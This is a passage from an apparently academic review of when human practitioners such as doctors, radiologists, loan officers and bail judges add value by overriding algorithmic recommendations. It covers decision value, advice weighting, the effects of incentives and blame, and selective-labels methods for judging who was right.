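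The radiologists in this study had no private information. They worked from the same images as the algorithms, so they must have read some of those images better than the algorithms did. An organisation might be able to capture this kind of expertise by training a better algorithm on the images it already has, but training on X-rays would not reveal what a patient told a doctor.

#### Information that adds little on average

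People can help to predict outcomes even when a model is clearly more accurate than they are. In another test by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time. A model that used 33 recorded features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The model sorted the photographs into three categories, and the participants' guesses still helped to predict success within each one.

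Using the doctors' decisions improved predictions for the bleeding patients only slightly. Alur and colleagues divided these patients into seven groups that no simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs) could usefully split further. The doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups. But when the researchers used the decisions to predict outcomes for 724 patients they had set aside, the average squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.

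They then considered rules under which the hospital would admit everyone in a group, send everyone home, or leave the decision to doctors. One rule consulted doctors for only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It needlessly admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no bad outcome, compared with 77.0% when doctors decided everything. However, it caught only 97.4% of the bad outcomes, below the guidelines' minimum of 99%. Two hospitals whose doctors had the same knowledge could therefore choose differently. One that accepted the guidelines' standard would have to reject this rule and consult doctors more often, while one that cared more about keeping beds free might adopt it.

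### When information would not change the decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that tests for residual expertise measure the wrong thing. A hospital consults a radiologist to make a better decision. If the radiologist's opinion raises the estimated probability of disease from 30% to 60%, but the hospital treats only patients above 80%, the opinion improves the prediction without changing whether the patient is treated.

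They propose measuring decision value instead, the gain from consulting a person, counted only where the answer would change the action taken. To calculate it, they define boundary regret. Let *a* be the action that looks best on the model's probability alone. After the person gives an opinion, the probability changes, and

boundary regret = expected reward of the best action now − expected reward of *a* now

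Boundary regret is zero if *a* is still the best action, and positive only if the opinion has moved the probability across the threshold at which another action becomes better. Averaged over all the opinions the person might give, it equals the value of asking for one. If some opinions would raise the probability, others must lower it, because the average must equal the model's estimate. Always choosing *a* would therefore do as well on average as not asking, so the whole gain from asking comes from the cases in which the action changes.

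#### An example with two actions

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and the doctor can treat or not treat. There is a 40% chance that a radiologist will say "present", which would raise the chance of disease to 60%, and a 60% chance that the radiologist will say "absent", which would lower it to 10%. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the model's original estimate (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%).

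In the first case, every correct decision earns 1 point and every mistake earns 0, so treatment is worthwhile above a 50% chance of disease. Based on the model's estimate alone, the doctor would not treat. If the radiologist says "present", treating earns 0.6 points on average and not treating earns 0.4, so boundary regret is 0.2. If the radiologist says "absent", the doctor still would not treat, so boundary regret is zero. The value of asking is the 0.4 chance that the radiologist says "present" times 0.2, or 0.08 points.

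The other rows of the table change only the rewards.

| Points for treating the sick | Points for not treating the healthy | Treat above | Action on the model alone | Opinion that would change it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Do not treat | "Present" | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | Treat | "Absent" | 0.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | Do not treat | None | 0 |

In the last row, a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed case, so even a 60% chance of disease does not justify treatment. The doctor therefore has no reason to consult the radiologist, although the radiologist knows as much as in the other two rows.

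#### Chest X-rays under three sets of costs

Shah and colleagues applied these three sets of rewards to 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had read the images for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. For each combination, they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. They estimated the probability of disease first from an image-reading model alone and then from the model and the radiologist together.

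The radiologists added a lot of predictive information. Shah and colleagues measured it by log-loss, a score that penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true. The average improvement was 0.387, which means the probability given to the correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.5 in a typical case. These radiologists would have scored highly on a test for residual expertise, regardless of how much harm their errors caused.

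The researchers then took the 10% of cases in which each radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model and counted how many of those readings would have changed the best action.

| More costly mistake | Treat above | Strongest disagreements that would change no action | Combinations in which the reader ever changed an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 11.2% | 25 of 25 |
| Missed disease, by five times | 1/6 | 28.3% | 25 of 25 |
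| False alarm, by five times | 5/6 | 97.4% | 7 of 25 |

When false alarms were weighted most heavily, 97.4% of the strongest disagreements would not have changed the decision, because the model rarely gave a probability near the decision threshold of 5/6 and a radiologist's opinion seldom moved one across it. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the cases in which radiologists most improved the prediction also tended to be those in which they most improved the decision (a correlation of 0.48), but this relationship disappeared under either unequal weighting.

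Shah and colleagues write that the gap between expertise and decision value is widest in high-stakes work, where one mistake is far worse than the other. Their results suggest that this depends on which mistake is worse. Doctors looking for a serious disease usually fear missing it more than raising a false alarm. When misses were treated as the worse mistake, more than 70% of the strongest disagreements would have changed the best action. The researchers included the setting with the 97.4% figure as a check, because their theory predicted that human opinions would have almost no value there.

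The figures also depend on estimated probabilities, which may be wrong. Shah and colleagues ran simulations in which a person's opinion could never change the best action. When they multiplied or divided the estimated odds by about 2.7, their method wrongly found decision value in 23% to 40% of cases. Using other radiologists as the standard of truth may also have exaggerated how much each one knew, because people with similar training can make the same mistakes.

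When a model is very accurate, human opinions may rarely change the decision under any set of costs. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with programs that sort small photographs into categories such as cats and lorries. The programs were so accurate that their probabilities were seldom near a threshold, and about 95% of people's strongest disagreements would have changed nothing under any of the three sets of costs.

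### When the stated costs are wrong

The argument about decision value holds if the organisation has stated its costs correctly. But wrong costs are a common form of misspecification, and overrides are one way an organisation might discover them.

The bleeding patients show how this could happen. Suppose a hospital treated all mistakes as equally bad and so used the most accurate cutoff, recommending admission only for scores above 7. Doctors admitted 86% of patients and the rule would admit 40%, so doctors would override at least 46% of its recommendations. If all these overrides were extra admissions, about 24% of these patients would have a bad outcome, compared with about 19% of everyone the rule wouldn't admit. The overrides would reveal only a little about which patients were in danger. They would mainly show that the hospital had set the cutoff too high, since admitting these patients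 is worthwhile if a missed haemorrhage is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission.

Boundary regret calculated from the hospital's equal costs could not reveal this, because it would use the same mistaken threshold as the rule. To measure the damage that wrong costs can do, Shah and colleagues used boundary regret to choose which X-rays a radiologist should review, once with equal costs and once with missed disease counted five times as heavily. When the radiologist could review up to a fifth of the images, the two lists had no images in common. If missed disease really was five times as bad, choosing by equal costs gave worse results at every level of review. The researchers recommend reporting results under several sets of costs, and say that choosing between contested goals is a matter for governance.

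#### Inferring costs from decisions

An organisation may be able to infer from its practitioners' decisions how bad they consider each kind of error. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse a method for doing this called inverse decision theory, using the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises the expected loss will treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If a doctor starts treating patients at a probability of 10%, then *c* is 0.1, and the doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

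Only uncertain cases reveal a doctor's threshold for treatment, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, however they weigh unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate the threshold *c* to within a margin *ε* is proportional to 1 ÷ (*p*<sub>c</sub> × *ε*), where *p*<sub>c</sub> measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the margin of error therefore doubles the number of decisions required.

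The method assumes that the observer knows what the doctor saw and how likely a heart attack was given those facts. That assumption can fail when the doctor has private information. A doctor who admits a patient with a recorded risk of 4% may be unusually worried about missing haemorrhages, or may have just learned that the patient takes blood thinners.

Mistaken beliefs can also look like strong preferences. Doctors in a survey cited by Abaluck and colleagues greatly overestimated the risk of brain haemorrhage from warfarin. From prescriptions alone, it would be hard to tell such doctors from those who know the true rate and consider a haemorrhage much worse than a stroke. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still infer how much worse some imperfect decision-makers consider one error than another. This is possible, for example, when a person ignores certain facts but makes the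 best use of the others. Laidlaw and Russell accept that it is impossible for poor decisions in general.

The swapping test can help distinguish private information from a disagreement about how serious each kind of error is. A doctor who is only more worried about missing haemorrhages will admit more patients at every score, but will have no way to choose between two patients with the same inputs, so swapping the decisions on those patients would do no harm on average. If practitioners override often and a large, well-matched test finds no residual expertise, habit, misjudged risks or a different weighting of errors are likelier explanations than private information. The organisation would still have to decide whether the practitioners' weighting of errors was better than its own.

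#### Measuring value without one set of costs

Organisations that cannot agree on how much each kind of error matters can still estimate whether human judgment adds useful information to an AI's prediction. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of human judgment as the extra reward an ideal decision-maker could earn by seeing both the human's decision and the AI's prediction, instead of the prediction alone. When the importance of different errors is unclear, they take the worst case across all proper scoring rules, which are ways of scoring probability forecasts that give forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs. An organisation using this method does not have to commit to one threshold, but the worst case may be very pessimistic, and the method cannot determine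 how errors should be weighed.

Both approaches also take the list of possible actions as fixed. An emergency doctor who is unsure about a bleeding patient can sometimes keep the patient under observation for a few hours or order another blood test. The doctor's opinion might justify one of these less intensive steps even if it would not justify admission, but an analysis that allowed only "admit" or "send home" would give that opinion no value.

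Boundary regret also leaves out what a disagreement could teach developers about other cases. If a doctor mentions that a patient with a score of 9 takes blood thinners, the information has no decision value because the hospital would have admitted the patient anyway. But it could still lead developers to correct the score.

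## Whether practitioners override in the right cases

Private information improves a practitioner's decisions only if the practitioner uses it in the cases where it is relevant and follows the model in the rest. A doctor who learns that a patient takes blood thinners has a reason to depart from the Glasgow-Blatchford score for that patient, but not for the next one, who takes none. Experiments with forecasters and radiologists suggest that people often give the model too much weight when they have information it lacks, and too little when they have no extra information.

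### Averaging one's own view with the model's

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, attribute much of this to a habit they call naive advice weighting. People make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and settle somewhere in between:

final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

The weight *w* stays the same from case to case, whether or not the person has valuable private information.

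In an invented example, a model forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. A planner reads the same sales history too optimistically and, from that alone, would forecast 120 for each. The planner also knows that a shop is about to promote the first product, and correctly expects this to add 60 sales. The model's data don't include the promotion.

| | Promoted product | Other product |
|---|---|---|
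| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 180 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 140 | 110 |
| Model's forecast plus the promotion | 160 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 160 | 100 |

Averaging the two forecasts gives a figure that is 20 too low for the promoted product and 10 too high for the other. No single weight works for both, because the correct *w* is 0.75 for the promoted product and zero for the other. The planner would do best to start from the model's forecast and add only the effect of the promotion.

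In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight when averaging them with their own, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25%. Someone who learns that a model ignores promotions knows when to correct it. If the model already includes them, raising its prediction for a promotion would count the promotion twice. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34%.

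An organisation can also ask people a different question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. The second question leads to more accurate forecasts if people use the data the algorithm already has inconsistently, because it keeps that inconsistency out of their answers. It has no advantage when forecasters are perfectly consistent, and a smaller one when they judge their private information erratically. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

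Naive advice weighting may help explain why small adjustments tended to make company forecasts worse while large ones improved them. The planner in the example moves the forecast by 40 when there is real news and by 10 when there is none. Both changes would look the same in a log that recorded only whether the planner changed the model's forecast.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

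Professionals make a similar mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists received AI predictions, contextual information the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average.

The study's original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the result to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and overlooking the correlation between the two. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that, in the study's first version, a model with both errors fitted the radiologists' beliefs better than 11 alternatives.

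Suppose a radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI, which flags diseased patients four times as often as healthy ones, then flags the image. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If it has reacted to the same shadow the radiologist already took into account, the flag adds no information and the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats every flag as new evidence but only doubles the odds will arrive at 67% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

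Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best system would assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Dividing the work this way would prevent overrides in the wrong cases, but only by preventing all overrides. Radiologists would no longer raise objections in the cases the AI decided alone, so the hospital would need another way to find the AI's faults there.

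### Microloans and explanations that contradict themselves

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators judged microloan applications with the help of an algorithm's recommendations. Evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, and the recommendation came either alone or with the algorithm's rationale. In all four conditions, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the gain varied.

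Evaluators can improve on an algorithm's decisions only by disagreeing with some of them. But Wang and colleagues found that the effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and too much of it made decisions worse. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes.

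Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator overrides the 40 most doubtful recommendations and is right in 30 cases and wrong in 10, so errors fall to 80. Encouraged, the evaluator overrides another 100 and is right in only 30. This removes 30 errors and adds 70, which leaves 120, 20 more than the algorithm would have made alone.

Evaluators therefore need a way to know when to stop. Wang and colleagues found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led to more disagreement, but not to better results. Evaluators were also more likely to disagree when they noticed a contradiction in the algorithm's output, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan with a steady income and a clean repayment record listed among the main reasons. Those disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

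A visible contradiction gives people a reason to trust the model less in a particular case. People who always give the model's recommendations the same weight have no such reason. Noticing the contradiction also requires no private information. An override based on a contradiction suggests a fault in the model's reasoning, whereas one based on what an applicant said in a meeting is more likely to reveal a missing input, so developers would look for the fault in different places.

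Lu says that showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed but made their overrides more selective. The evaluators rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, describe a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made better decisions when they had plenty of information as well as machine-generated explanations.

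Explanations do not always help people find errors. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw more of the model's reasoning caught a smaller share of its mistakes.

### Loan officers who overruled refusals

One Chinese lender wanted its staff to override its AI more often. It had fully automated its small-business lending from 2021 until mid-2023. A legal cap on interest rates then made it harder to offset high risks with high rates, and the AI refused so many applicants that the business could not grow, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The AI still analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. The officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application.

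Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. Officers also lent more than the AI proposed (about 162,000 yuan on average, against 127,000) and charged less interest (14.5% against 18.2%). The study measures an officer's contribution to each loan as

100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

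In the April 2026 revision, the officers' effect on profit relative to the AI averaged 0.2% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, and officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. In the December 2025 version, the average was about −0.5%. For loans the AI would have refused, the December version estimated the AI's profit using its recommended interest rates, while the revision used the lower average rate on the previous month's loans. Because the average changed sign between versions, it doesn't show whether the officers helped overall, and the differences between loans are more informative.

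#### When officers added or lost value

Officers wrote comments to justify their decisions, and Chen and colleagues used these to identify soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as data. For example, one officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and would support the business. The table shows how the officer's contribution differed between loans with each feature and other loans.

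| Feature of the loan | Difference, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer approved the loan at one of the busiest hours | −0.23 |
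| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The number of approvals counted towards the department's targets, and the company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen to create pressure. Officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes to the AI's terms. The lower profits from borrowers from an officer's home province suggest that favouritism mattered more than any useful local knowledge. The company assigned applications at random, so it is unlikely to have given officers worse applicants from their home provinces.

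The loss was largest with borrowers who also owed money elsewhere. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI should have an advantage in complicated cases and these borrowers were tagged on the officers' screens. But the officers may have trusted the AI as much as usual and just found these borrowers hard to assess.

The study's 12 measures, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. A lender could use the measures to improve working conditions, but not to predict which overrides to trust.

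#### Estimating what the AI would have earned

No one can observe what would have happened under the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption in the study. If an officer lends twice what the AI advised and the extra debt causes the borrower to default, the calculation assumes the same default on the AI's smaller loan. It therefore leaves out much of the harm in the cases where an override did the most damage.

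Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they excluded borrowers who had defaulted. They also report that the company eventually recovers the principal on nearly all its loans. This makes the patterns more credible, but excluding defaults cannot show how many of those defaults the officers caused.

The data also cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping records of applicants it rejects. If an applicant told an officer that their business was failing, the officer would probably refuse the loan, and the case would not appear in the data. The soft information in the data is therefore mostly favourable, and Liu argues that the study probably overstates how much soft information helps. Chen and colleagues learned from the company that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI has approved. Liu suggests counting these refusals, because they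 would matter little if officers refused less than 5% of the loans the AI approved, but a great deal if they refused 20% to 30%.

The missing records also make error capture impossible to calculate. If the AI wrongly refused a sound business and the officer agreed, the data would not show the mistake.

### How pay and blame affect overrides

Until 1 July 2024, the lender did not explicitly count the quality of officers' loans when it evaluated them. From that date, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on those loans. After the change, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points, and the loss associated with a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31. However, the loss at the busiest hours rose from almost nothing to 0.60, and the loss when officers were behind their colleagues rose from 0.60 to 0.94.

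Chen and colleagues suggest that officers used soft information more carefully once loan quality mattered, but that the extra effort made them more vulnerable to fatigue. They compared two halves of a year, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time as it introduced the new policy, so the policy may not be the only cause.

Incentives and feedback can also change how often people follow an algorithm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Greiner and co-authors in which people estimated Airbnb prices. Participants relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their performance, and they performed no worse. In another experiment, by Dargnies and co-authors, the share of managers who handed hiring over to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when managers learned how well they had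 chosen workers. More reliance helps if an algorithm is usually better, but neither result shows that people became better at choosing when to disagree.

Practitioners may also fear blame. Suppose a practitioner thinks there is a probability *q* that a recommendation is wrong. As before, *G* is the benefit of overriding a wrong recommendation and *L* the harm of overriding a right one. Let *B* be the extra personal cost of having overridden a recommendation that turns out to be right, such as a reprimand. The practitioner will then override only if

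*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × (*L* + *B*), or *q* > (*L* + *B*) ÷ (*G* + *L* + *B*)

If *G* and *L* are both 1 and there is no blame (*B* = 0), the practitioner overrides whenever the recommendation is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If *B* is 2, the threshold rises to 75%. A practitioner who is 60% sure that the model is wrong will then accept the recommendation, which is over-acceptance. The remaining overrides will have higher precision, so an organisation that looked only at precision might think its staff were using their discretion well.

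Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence from bail hearings that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the underlying prediction. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright concludes that algorithms can influence decisions through preferences as well as predictions.

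Fear of blame is one possible cause of this effect. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits another crime. Some of the judges may have wanted to be lenient all along and been afraid to, so the advice did not necessarily lead them to decide badly. But their agreement with it is poor evidence that they thought it was right.

Practitioners who are protected from blame may still override unfairly or inaccurately. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes Albright's research on a Kentucky bail reform that set a default recommendation based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

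### When people accept the worst advice

Some evidence suggests that practitioners can be more likely to override right recommendations than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on an algorithm's least accurate recommendations. Fear of blame alone would not explain this, because it would still leave practitioners more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones.

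This pattern would undermine the case for treating overrides as reports of model errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If monitors override 10% of the right ones but only 5% of the wrong ones, they make 95 overrides, of which 5 catch an error. Override precision is then about 5%, while the model's overall error rate is 10%. Someone looking for the model's mistakes would find more by checking the same number of recommendations at random, and slightly more still by checking only accepted ones.

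The Allegheny hotline workers and the experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores were more likely to reject wrong scores than correct ones, but both groups could form their own view of each case. People who have no independent view of a case may struggle to recognize even a very bad recommendation.

People who hold a firm view can still be swayed by an AI. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted one close to 0% or 100%, and less when they had been unsure. This happened whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was.

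A fixed weight can produce this result. Suppose people treat the "over 21" message as an estimate of 70% and always move a fifth of the way towards it. Someone who starts at 0% moves 14 points, while someone who starts at 50% moves 4. Two rules fitted the participants' average behaviour better than a modified version of Bayes' rule, and one of them works in much this way. This suggests that naive advice weighting may extend beyond sales forecasts.

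The participants kept part of their original opinions. If two people received the same message and their first estimates differed by 10 points, their final estimates still differed by at least 7 on average. Large concessions may also have been sensible, because few people can be certain of a stranger's age from a photograph. The same habit would be more dangerous in a doctor whose patient has just mentioned taking blood thinners. The doctor would have good reason to be confident, but would move furthest toward the score when it was missing an important fact.

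### Admissions officers who were not swayed

An experiment at a selective American university found little sign that admissions officers accepted a model's scores too readily. They saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the applicant was to be admitted given the university's past decisions. Lee and colleagues built two versions of the model from slightly different historical data. The versions were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which version's score to display.

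Lee and colleagues found no meaningful increase in admissions, on average, when officers were shown the higher of an applicant's two scores, even when the two were far apart. If officers had followed the score, those applicants would have been admitted more often. The officers seem to have treated it as one piece of information among many, alongside essays and letters of recommendation.

The design can show whether the score influenced decisions, but not whether those decisions were good. Officers may have recognised unreliable scores and corrected for them, or they may have hardly looked at the scores. If they hardly looked, an officer who admitted an applicant with a score of 3 would not really have been rejecting the model's advice, and the university would learn little about the model by studying such decisions.

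The contrast with the bail judges may come from the form of the advice. The judges received an explicit recommendation to be lenient, which could make leniency less risky for them personally. The university's scores were meant to direct officers' attention and did not recommend admitting or rejecting anyone. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The settings differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

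### Few overrides do not mean few errors

An override rate can be low because the model works well, because practitioners fear blame, or because they cannot recognise the model's errors. In the invented example below, two lenders each receive 1,000 recommendations from their models.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 15 | 15 |
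| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 185 |

Both lenders have an override rate of 2% and an override precision of 75%. An auditor who investigated every override would find no difference between them, although Lender B's model makes eight times as many errors as Lender A's. Error capture is 60% at Lender A and 7.5% at Lender B, but neither lender can calculate it without checking some of the recommendations its staff accepted.

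## How to find out who was right after an override

Lenders often can't tell which recommendations were wrong, because they learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan. If an officer approves an applicant the model would refuse, repayment or default eventually shows who was right, but if the officer refuses an applicant the model would approve, nobody finds out. Researchers call this lack of outcomes for some decisions the selective labels problem.

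In bail cases, courts can see whether a defendant returns only if the defendant is released. Hiring has the same problem, because firms see job tenure only for the people they hire.

### How missing outcomes mislead

Suppose a model recommends approving 800 of 1,000 loan applications and refusing 200. Officers approve 40 of the 200, and 30 of those borrowers repay. They also refuse 60 of the 800. Of the 740 loans that both the model and the officers favoured, 37 (5%) default.

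The lender has no outcomes for the 60 applicants its officers turned away. The table shows two possibilities that both fit the lender's records.

| | Officers spotted bad risks | Officers refused people at random |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 48 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Correct overrides, out of 100 | 78 | 33 |
| Default rate if the lender had approved all 800 | 10.6% | 5% |

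In the first case, the lender's records make the model look better than it is. Its approvals appear to have a default rate of 5%, but only because officers removed most of the bad risks. In the second case, the records overstate how often the officers' overrides were right. The lender can check only the 40 approvals, and based on those alone, override precision appears to be 75% when it is actually 33%.

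If *h* is the number of refused applicants who would have defaulted, override precision is (30 + *h*) ÷ 100. Since *h* can range from 0 to 60, we can tell from the records alone only that precision is between 30% and 90%.

Error capture is even harder to estimate, because some of the 160 applicants whom both the model and the officers refused may have been good customers.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

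Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in their study of bail. They examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's scoring tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants.

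Judges detained 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Among released defendants, misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) was 14.8 percentage points more common when the judge had overridden a recommendation to detain. That does not prove the judges wrong, because they may have picked the safest of the high-risk defendants. The figure also excludes the people they detained against the tool's advice.

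#### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge might override the tool only because she accepts more risk than its designers did. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 84% of defendants and she releases the 90% with the lowest risk scores. She has overridden some recommendations, but she ranks defendants exactly as the tool does.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants:

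effect of the judge's discretion = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>

*M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. The difference is zero if the judge differs from the algorithm only in leniency, positive if the judge is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, and negative if the judge is better.

#### Using near-random assignment

The researchers could observe *M*<sub>judge</sub> directly. They had to estimate *M*<sub>algorithm</sub> from differences between judges, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained.

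Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw defendants of about the same average risk. If one judge releases 75% and another releases 95%, the second judge's results contain information about the kind of people the first judge detains.

#### Extrapolating to detained defendants

A judge who released every defendant with a score below some cutoff would reveal that group's true misconduct rate. Few judges do this, but the researchers could plot the misconduct rate among the group members each judge released against that judge's release rate for the group, fit a straight line, and read its value at a release rate of 100%.

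In an invented example, judges who release 80% of a group see a misconduct rate of 12% among those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at full release. This is the estimated rate for the whole group, including the people most judges detain.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a series of cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate. They then calculated how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for luck in some judges' results.

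Without near-random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have ranged from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same two shares in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

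The 2023 working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. It depends on the small gap between the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released, which was 15.9%, and the estimated rate for all defendants, which was 14.7% with a standard error of 1 point.

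The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. Its standard error is 6 points, and it depends little on the straight line. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and made no assumption about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

These results describe each judge's decisions as a whole. A judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have made many correct overrides, and the method can't identify which ones were correct.

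#### What set the better judges apart

To see why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues split them into a weaker group, who each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group made up of the rest. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points on average, and the stronger ones lowered it by 1.5.

Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants with similar records. A court that monitored only how often its judges overrode the tool, and for which defendants, could not have told the two groups apart. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

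A judge's experience, sex, race, political party or law degree didn't predict performance either. Law enforcement was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The most likely explanation is that the groups differed in how they used private information.

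Much of that information was in a report that judges received before each hearing. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though those factors did help predict misconduct.

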